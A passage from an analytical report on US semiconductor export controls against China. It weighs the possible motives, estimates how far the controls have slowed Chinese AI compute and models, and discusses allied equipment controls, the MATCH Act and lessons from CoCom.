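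| Human rights | Police and surveillance suppliers in any abusive state | After abuses | End the abuses |
| Industrial policy | Goods in which American firms face foreign competition | When American firms lose ground | Open markets or sell less |
| Domestic politics | Well-known Chinese firms, with exceptions for strong lobbies | Around elections and fights in Congress | Whatever plays well at home |
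| Race to advanced AI | Compute for training leading models | As AI improves, until someone wins | None |

Military denial is the hardest of these aims to tell apart from preventive action. *Rethinking Export Controls* (Dallas, 2024) describes American policy since at least 2018 as a return to a Cold War-style strategy of degrading Chinese military capabilities. One objection to this description is that the chip controls apply to online retailers as well as missile designers. Another is that most weapons run on older chips, which the rules largely don't restrict.

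Kot has a good answer to the point about retailers. Since the 1990s, the United States had approved exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. That policy works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. This became harder as the Chinese state gained more control over private companies and the civilian and military industries became more closely linked, and Washington eventually restricted exports to the whole country. Kot warns that this account rests on a single case, but it shows that a government worried only about China's military could have written very broad rules.

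A better test is whether Washington would be satisfied by reliable proof that a chip would stay in civilian hands. Such proof should reassure a government that fears only military use, but not one that fears China's overall strength, since civilian growth adds to that too. Before 2026, BIS offered Chinese buyers of the most advanced chips no practical way to supply it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts the existing controls, which gave China no route to better access, with a proposed Secure Chips Agreement that would loosen them if inspectors could verify China's assurances. The lack of such a route supports the preventive reading up to 2025. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which requires buyers to screen their customers, fits better with the narrower aim of preventing military use.

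Human rights explain much less. In October 2019 BIS put Hikvision, SenseTime and other surveillance suppliers on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, and a policy driven by human rights would have kept targeting companies linked to abuses. The performance thresholds are poorly suited to that purpose, because recognising faces takes far less compute than training a leading language model. BIS has not offered to lift them if the abuses end. In 2025 the United States also approved large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. CEPA's *Export Controls* more plausibly claims that fear of rising authoritarian power motivates American policy. On that view, Americans fear China's growth partly because of its political system, though the controls do not aim to change that system.

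The export controls do not seem to have been mainly industrial policy, since a government that mainly wants to help its chip companies does not usually forbid them to sell in one of their largest markets. The two policies did come close together, as Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion for American semiconductors, two months before the first chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) later listed intense geopolitical competition and a weaker industrial base among the problems that Biden's economic programme had to address. The subsidies were industrial policy, but the export controls cost money to the same firms that the subsidies were supposed to help.

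Domestic politics influenced the form of the rules more than the choice of target. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) criticize most accounts for explaining the technology conflict through threats and power, and look at domestic institutions instead. BIS can skip public consultation, which makes export controls an easy choice for a president who wants to act quickly on China. Companies have also learned to use the rivalry, with technology executives warning that regulation at home would help China win (Thibaut 2025). But the controls grew tighter under presidents of both parties, so no single election or lobby accounts for them.

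*Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) gives a deeper version of the domestic explanation. It analyses official American statements on technology and China from January 2009 to March 2024, when policymakers gradually gave up the idea that trade makes conflict less likely and came to describe China as an adversary in a great-power competition. Bode and colleagues found no master plan, and they deny that China's rise made the change inevitable. If they are right, the policy was less calculated than the bargaining models imply. It could still be preventive, because officials can act on an expected power shift whatever led them to expect it. But a policy that depends on a prevailing narrative can also change quickly when a president adopts a different one.

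A race to build advanced AI first would explain the emphasis on training chips. It explains the equipment controls less well, since keeping chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories can take years to reduce China's supply of compute. BIS also released the first rules seven weeks before the launch of ChatGPT, when few officials spoke publicly of such a race. Still, the motives of winning a race and preventing a shift in power overlap a good deal. If the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system could dictate terms to the others, losing the race would itself be a sudden power shift. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes another purpose for controls, to guard AI chips like enriched uranium so that rogue actors cannot get them. That concern would lead to licensing across most of the world, as in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and has little to do with China's rise.

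The steady widening of the rules from 2022 to 2024 is weak evidence of which motive was at work. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the rules also widened steadily under CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Nvidia's redesigned chips gave BIS a reason to extend its rules in 2023 even if its aims had not changed.

### Competition or containment

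A state can compete with a rival by improving its own technology, or contain the rival by restricting what it can get. Lee and Maher (2022), in *US economic statecraft and great power competition*, distinguish competition from containment and divide each into an economic and a technological form. In their account, Washington's choice depends on the kind of economic capability officials think a rival has and the kind of security challenge they think it poses.

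Lee and Maher use Japan in the 1980s as their example of competition without containment. The United States pressed Japan to limit its exports, accept a change in exchange rates and sign agreements on semiconductors. Washington never imposed comprehensive export controls on Japan or created anything like today's Entity List for its companies. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, describes the same episode as the last time the United States tried to stop a competitor's growth. Lee and Maher's distinction seems more useful here, because the United States wanted Japanese companies to sell less and buy more but did not try to keep them from making advanced chips.

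Lee and Maher concluded in an article published on 3 October 2022 that Washington was containing particular Chinese companies but was not systematically separating the two economies. The first chip controls, issued four days later, extended technological containment to the country as a whole. Nordin (2023) calls them "unprecedented in scope and intent" because they replaced the company-by-company approach with controls on the whole semiconductor supply chain.

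However, the United States has not tried to contain China's whole economy. Most trade continued, and even the strict remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts the systems that recommend products and posts, which are among the most profitable commercial uses of AI. A government trying to slow China's overall growth would be unlikely to have made that exception. The preventive reading is therefore strongest when limited to the claim that Washington tried to hold back one group of technologies because officials expected them to determine much of the future balance of power.

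### Can a leading state be declining?

In the bargaining models, a state can be far ahead and still count as declining if it expects its lead to shrink. The preventive reading treats the United States as declining in this sense, even though American companies lead in AI and design most of the world's AI chips.

America's overall decline relative to China was real but may have stopped. On World Bank figures at market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2021, but by 2024 it was less than two-thirds the size. Some writers think China is now the declining power (for example, *The Problem Is That China Is Declining*, RealClearWorld, 2021). If so, the theory implies that China has a reason to act before its position worsens, and that the United States can wait. Officials in 2022 could not have known that the economic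 trend was turning, but the change makes general economic decline a weak explanation for keeping the controls since then.

Officials had more cause to worry about their lead in technology. The chair of a US commission on AI wrote in his foreword to the Carnegie Endowment's *US-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) that a "second technological superpower, China, has emerged" with astonishing speed. Sullivan later recalled in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans had long assumed their lead would last, and perhaps even sustain itself. ITIF goes further and argues that the campaign against Huawei failed partly because Washington overestimated how much power it still had. These judgements are all about a narrowing gap, and they could be true without China being ahead.

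Preventive theory fits the American position best in its focus on a feared future. In 2022 Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier" and expected it to produce new military and intelligence capabilities. A government that believes this may worry more about a small Chinese advance in AI than a large one in shipbuilding, because it cannot rule out that the AI advance will suddenly become decisive.

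But almost any leading state can imagine losing its lead, so this version of the theory is hard to disprove. Sullivan's speech gave no estimate of how quickly China would catch up without controls. "As large of a lead as possible" is also more than the theory requires. In the bargaining model, the leading state only has to keep its rival below the level at which peace becomes worse than war. A state that seeks the largest possible lead might want to be ahead for its own sake. Moon and Yeon, in *Clashes of techno-statecraft*, attribute the rivalry to both countries' pursuit of technological superiority for prosperity, security and prestige, which a state could pursue without expecting to decline. The best defence of the preventive reading is that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, so a cautious government would leave a wide margin.

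### Why sell the chips again?

The Trump administration's decisions in 2025 to reopen sales of the H20, and then of the much stronger H200, are hard to reconcile with a preventive aim, because a state trying to prevent a power shift would not normally sell its rival the means to bring one about.

Supporters of the sales argued that selling chips would slow China more than a ban would. AI developers write their programs for a particular family of chips, and most use CUDA, Nvidia's software. Rewriting a large program for Huawei's chips takes time and skilled engineers. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to make that effort, and Huawei loses the revenue and customer feedback it needs to improve. The United States also keeps the option of cutting off the supply in a crisis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese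 developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

In the bargaining model, selling chips to China and banning their sale can both serve a preventive aim. Suppose a ban holds China's bargaining strength to 0.4 for five periods, but China uses that time to build its own industry and then rises to 0.6 permanently. Selling chips keeps it at 0.5 throughout. Compared with selling, the ban leaves the United States better off by 0.1 in each of the first five periods and worse off by 0.1 in every later period. If a gain in the next period is worth 0.9 of the same gain now, selling is better for the United States by about 0.18 in total. If the ban holds China back for seven periods, banning is better. Two officials with the same preventive aim could therefore disagree about selling the H20 because they disagree about how long China would need to replace it.

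Some of the policy fits this argument. Sales can keep China dependent only if it cannot make equivalent chips, and Washington kept its controls on chipmaking equipment. It also kept its presumption of denial for applications to export Nvidia's B200. The H200 decision in effect brought back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, under which China buys older chips than American companies use.

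The argument is weaker for the H200 than for the H20. Lutnick had defended sales of the H20 by saying that China was not getting even America's third-best chip. Five months later Trump approved the H200, the second-best, which has a processing score almost seven times that of the H20. China would gain much more compute but would not obviously become any more dependent. ITIF's account of Huawei supports the claim that bans push Chinese firms to find substitutes, but it also describes strong government support for Huawei, which Beijing could continue however many Nvidia chips it allowed in.

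Other details of the policy have little to do with dependence. The revenue shares that the government demanded on H20 and H200 sales make American chips more expensive, or less profitable to sell, and a seller trying to make its customers dependent would do the opposite. Those terms look more like a way to raise money. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also fits the dependence argument poorly, because Washington restricted rentals while it was licensing sales. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is about as dependent as a customer can be, since the supplier can end its access overnight, whereas an H200 in Shanghai is hard to take back.

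The sales therefore do not refute the preventive reading of the Biden administration's rules, which matched its officials' stated wish for the largest possible lead. But they make it hard to explain all chip policy since 2025 in the same way. If a ban counts as preventive because it denies China compute, and a sale counts as preventive because it keeps China dependent, no decision about chips could count against the theory. Supporters could make their version testable by saying in advance when sales should stop, such as at a given volume of Huawei chips or a given share of Chinese developers leaving CUDA, but the January 2026 rule contains no such condition.

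## How much have the controls slowed China's AI?

Nobody can directly observe whether the controls have changed the course of the power shift, so researchers measure things that should contribute to China's bargaining strength, such as how many AI chips it has and how good its models are.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, wants much tighter controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he puts China eight months behind the United States in AI in 2026 and expects it to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. He also thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Other estimates are fairly close to his first two figures. The third is a judgement, and he does not explain how he reached it.

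### China's share of the world's compute

In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, smaller than before. This count leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 at roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise the share to about 7.5 per cent, not far from the first estimate.

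*Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives China a much larger share. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. These totals count weak and strong chips equally. China's total is probably also too high, because Harithas expected Nvidia to deliver 1.9 million H20s and similar chips there over 2024 and 2025, and the US and Chinese governments later obstructed H20 sales.

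Harithas thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American ones. A data centre in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of what Huawei can assemble from its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026, partly from satellite images, that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about five times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, but only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

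### Chinese chips and the memory they need

China's share of new chip production is smaller than its share of chips in use, because it has bought so many abroad. About a million Nvidia processors reached China legally in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B.

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Somala 2026), a study for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of current output. Somala expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured by processing score, Huawei's chips would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei would produce a little under 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The upper end of the study's uncertainty range is 6 per cent.

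Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Somala expects half of the 1.5 million chips to use slower memory. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards, and only about 240,000, or one in six, would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

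This forecast already allows for rapid growth in Chinese memory production. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times as its chips improve, so it still has about 100 times as much compute.

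Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of Huawei's new processors, and it does so without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the equipment controls keep out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Somala finds that Huawei's strongest chip of 2026 can do about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* ranks one version of the same chip higher, between the H100 and the H200.

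Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that replacing one Nvidia GB300 takes roughly three to five Huawei chips for running a finished model, but eight to ten for training a leading one.

McGuire's figure of 2 per cent looks reasonable beside the other estimates. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put Chinese output at 1 to 2 per cent of American output in 2026, based on how many processors and how much memory China could make. Somala's figure is higher, but it compares only Huawei and Nvidia, and it includes chips that Huawei can build only with foreign memory.

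### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and considered it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) places it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI adapted its method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced the same month, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

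McGuire's eight-month estimate may well come from CAISI, so the two figures should not count as separate evidence. CAISI is also part of the government department that runs the export controls. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and Epoch AI found a similar average gap with its own index of model capabilities. DeepSeek's own technical paper gives a smaller gap, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used two indexes to assess Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, and got quite different results.

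| Source | Date | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Leading models on Epoch's index | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | Its own assessment of V4 | 3 to 6 |
| NIST | May 2026 | V4 on CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

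The last two rows differ because the indexes give weight to different skills. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, bases 58 per cent of its index on short coding problems and tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It is much weaker at hacking, which British and American government testers assessed in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

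News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. But models of different ability get similar scores when a test is too easy. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both got 96 per cent. On a harder programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78 per cent.

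These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or announced. If American companies keep stronger models to themselves for longer, as scaling01 suspects, the real gap is wider.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development, according to McGuire. They have an obvious reason to say so when asking Washington to lift the controls, so their actions and their statements to investors are better evidence.

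In July 2026 someone leaked a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. In the version that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham examined, Liang said DeepSeek had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. They find his ratio plausible for running models but too favourable to Huawei for training them. According to Somala, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

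Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months.

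Moonshot's warning allows a rough check on McGuire's figure of 18 to 24 months. If all Chinese progress slowed to half its present pace while American progress continued as before, an eight-month gap would grow by one month every two months. It would take 20 months to reach 18 months and 32 months to reach 24. The gap would grow more slowly if each delayed release were a bigger improvement. McGuire's figure is therefore possible, but even a severe new restriction would probably take about two years to produce it.

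### Why the effect is hard to measure

The controls took a long time to have much effect. Before the December 2024 memory controls came into force, Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Somala estimates is enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Somala expects the stock to run out in 2026, so Huawei's 2025 output is a poor guide to the memory controls' eventual effect.

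Chips also stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress calculates that companies have trained leading models on recent generations of chips for about four years on average. An Nvidia H800 that a Chinese company bought legally in early 2023 may still be in use at the end of 2026. Companies need time, too, to build data centres, train models on the new chips and release the results. For these reasons, the models of 2024 and 2025 were a poor test of rules that BIS issued in October 2022 and had to fix a year later.

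The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese developers would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market, because they have less money. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Beijing has also added to the chip shortage by blocking imports of some Nvidia chips and steering companies towards domestic ones.

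Chinese developers' use of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has helped hide the effects of the shortage. Distillation lets a company with few chips copy some of the results of a company with many. American developers began to clamp down on it at about the same time as BIS restricted remote access, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change the chip controls caused.

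China's AI is about five to eight months behind that of the United States on the broader measures. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much the controls have slowed China, unless China would have overtaken the United States without them.

### What one decision about chips can do

The effect on compute is easier to calculate than the effect on models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing score as an H100, so the sale would be worth about 3 million H100s. With Somala's figures for 2026 output, in millions of H100s, the ratio of Nvidia's compute to China's would be

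23 / 0.88 ≈ 26 without the sale, and

23 / (0.88 + 3) ≈ 6 with it.

If every H200 for China replaced one H100's worth of chips for other customers, Nvidia would have 20 million left to sell elsewhere and the ratio would be about 5.

The ratio falls so sharply because China starts with so little. Giving the same 3 million chips to American companies would raise it only from 26 to about 30. Selling China just 300,000 H200s would leave it above 19. This supports the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) view that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than which ones.

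These ratios are rough, because Nvidia sells to many countries and the United States and China both have other chip designers. The Institute for Progress used a fuller model that includes other American chips and different assumptions about Chinese demand. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The Institute also estimated that allowing sales of the B30A, a stronger chip that Washington decided not to let Nvidia sell to China, would have cut the American advantage from 31 times to less than four. In the most aggressive scenario, China would have gained slightly more compute than the United States.

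By the time Tom's Hardware reported on Huawei's 2026 revenue, Washington had agreed to license the H200, but Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. The ratio for new chips in 2026 is therefore probably closer to 26 than to 6.

### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), published by Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of China's AI innovations. DW, the German broadcaster, describes Chinese firms turning to "good enough" open models because they could not get the best chips.

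Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and the research firm TrendForce forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that shares in CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory used in computers, rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading. They also report that ByteDance has since agreed to buy $7 billion of CXMT's products.

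The delivery company Meituan also says it trained a very large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the claim technically plausible and estimate that the training took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Meituan seems to have designed the model around its chips' limited memory, and independent tests rank it below the leading models. China can evidently train large models without Nvidia's chips, but it needs more chips and more engineering to do so.

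Huawei's share of the market can rise simply because Nvidia has left it, so the revenue figures are less impressive than they look. The Institute for Progress also argues that Beijing would not scale back its plans for a domestic chip industry if American chips became available. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so at present an imported chip mostly adds to China's compute rather than replacing a domestic chip. That argument will weaken if Chinese production catches up with demand.

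The chip controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, while the equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can make. For now the limit on supply seems to matter more, since Huawei could sell many more chips if it had enough memory to build them.

Software may be a more lasting benefit to China, because Huawei now gets the customer feedback that supporters of Nvidia sales had wanted to deny it. Somala thinks this feedback could eventually make Huawei's software competitive with Nvidia's, although it remains years behind. Equipment controls do little to stop Huawei from learning from its customers.

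Chinese companies' efficiency is a weaker argument against the controls. They have become good at saving compute, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which NIST compared costs. But Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips.

### Slower than what?

People who disagree about whether the controls "worked" are often discussing different claims. The evidence is against one of these, that China's AI now improves more slowly than it did before the controls. An analysis by scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 is also closer to the American frontier than the average Chinese model has been since 2023.

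China's AI is probably improving more slowly than it would have without the controls, and this is the claim that matters for preventive action. Chinese developers want more Nvidia chips than they can get, and training on Huawei's takes longer and costs more. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in about five. Developers also need compute for the experiments that come before such a run. But no study cited here estimates how many months of delay the chip shortage has caused, so the effect could be anywhere from very small to most of the gap with American AI.

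The third claim is that the controls have slowed China for good, which nobody can know yet. Using an optimistic estimate of Chinese memory production, Somala finds that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100s' worth of compute in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but well over ten times Huawei's present output. Forecasts of this kind have also been wrong before. CSIS notes that SMIC made 7-nanometre chips in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible with its older machines.

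The most important uncertainty is whether China can build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Somala does not expect Chinese-made machines to affect production until after 2030. Harithas reports that Huawei was allegedly testing a prototype and aiming for volume production by 2027. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030, because it may have such machines by then and will have fewer problems supplying electricity.

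### It depends on when very capable AI arrives

If AI that could shift the balance of power arrives in 2027, the controls will have had little time to work. Chinese laboratories will mostly be using chips they already own or rent, and will be some months behind. A few months could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would pull away faster. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in 2026 that this may already have begun. From past trends, scaling01 expected Chinese models to take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. K3, however, was only about five months behind on the same index.

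The controls should have their greatest effect if such AI arrives between about 2028 and 2030. By then China will have used up its stockpile of memory, and its own factories will still supply only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. Harithas expects that training a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030. China can probably gather enough chips for today's largest training runs, but gathering millions for one model would be much harder.

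If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have achieved little, or even made China stronger by helping it build an industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

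## Can the United States and its allies keep the controls working?

Export controls work only as long as nobody else supplies the goods. An American tariff hurts Chinese exporters even if no other country joins in, but an American ban on chipmaking machines achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company sells China similar ones. A ban on chips likewise achieves little if a dealer in Malaysia can resell them to China. The controls also have to last for years, because they should matter most if very capable AI arrives between about 2028 and 2030. That would require continued cooperation from several governments and from companies that lose billions of dollars in sales.

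How many governments have to agree depends on the product. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China by itself. Nikon, in Japan, also makes the older kind of lithography machine that Chinese factories now rely on, so the Dutch and Japanese governments both have to block sales of those. American and Japanese companies compete to sell many of the other tools in a chip factory, so controls on those tools require both the United States and Japan.

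### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

The older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine patterns. The best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by projecting it through a film of water. SMIC uses these machines to make its 7-nanometre chips by printing a single layer in several passes, which is slow and spoils more chips. Tokyo Electron supplies machines that coat each silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and develop the film after exposure, and others for etching, cleaning and depositing layers.

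The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with Washington to go further. Japan's rules took effect that July. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered the better immersion machines. A year later the Dutch government added two older models.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
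| First broad rule in force | October 2022 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Names China | Yes | No | No |
| What mainly triggers a licence | The machine, the factory, the buyer or the involvement of American staff | The machine | The machine (23 types) |

The last row matters most in practice. Under the American rules, even an ordinary machine can need a licence if it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese rules depend mainly on the machine itself, so a supplier could sell such a factory any machine that was not on the control list. They also left engineers freer to maintain equipment already in China. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the second Trump administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict maintenance by ASML and Tokyo Electron staff.

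Lithography machines regularly need parts, software and adjustment, so a Chinese factory that lost its supplier's engineers would probably lose output gradually, even if it kept all its machines. Governments have no similar way to limit the use of an AI chip once it has reached China.

Washington could have used its foreign direct product rules to control these machines itself. In December 2024 it exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the new equipment rule because both had their own controls. Congress may now endanger that arrangement.

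### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill to make allied equipment controls as strict as American ones. The US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on sales and servicing, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries. The bill targets immersion machines and support for those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

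Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 4 December 2026. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that day, in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, along with two bills on chips. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law. Negotiators softened an earlier version that would have banned servicing of restricted machines, and the current one lets companies ask Washington for permission.

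Dutch ministers object mainly to who makes the decision. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also voiced serious concerns. Chinese state media have an interest in publicising quarrels between allies, but these were public statements by senior officials.

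The Netherlands already restricts much of the same equipment, so the two governments could still agree on rules that the Dutch adopt as their own. The 150-day deadline makes such an agreement harder for a Dutch minister to defend at home. ASML also expects to earn about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue in China, and tighter rules would cost it some of that revenue whichever government wrote them.

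### What happened to the Cold War controls

The United States and its allies imposed similar controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including dual-use ones such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. CoCom was not based on a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

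*Hard Then, Harder Now*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws three lessons from CoCom, one of which is that such controls grow. They grew because Soviet civilian and military industry overlapped, presidents used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for other things, and American politicians competed to look tough. In the 1970s the Pentagon began to focus less on finished products and more on the know-how to make them. The Bucy Report of 1976 argued that ordinary commercial computers should be controlled because they increased the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. As the lists lengthened, the controls became harder to enforce, and suppliers had more reason to defect.

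CoCom's controls also leaked. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than earlier ones. Investigators traced the improvement to milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of CoCom's rules. The Soviets also used spies and middlemen in third countries to get restricted technology.

The third lesson is that enforcement divides allies. When Washington thought its partners were too lax, it imposed controls directly on their companies, which caused political crises within its alliances. The MATCH Act would impose controls on ASML in much the same way.

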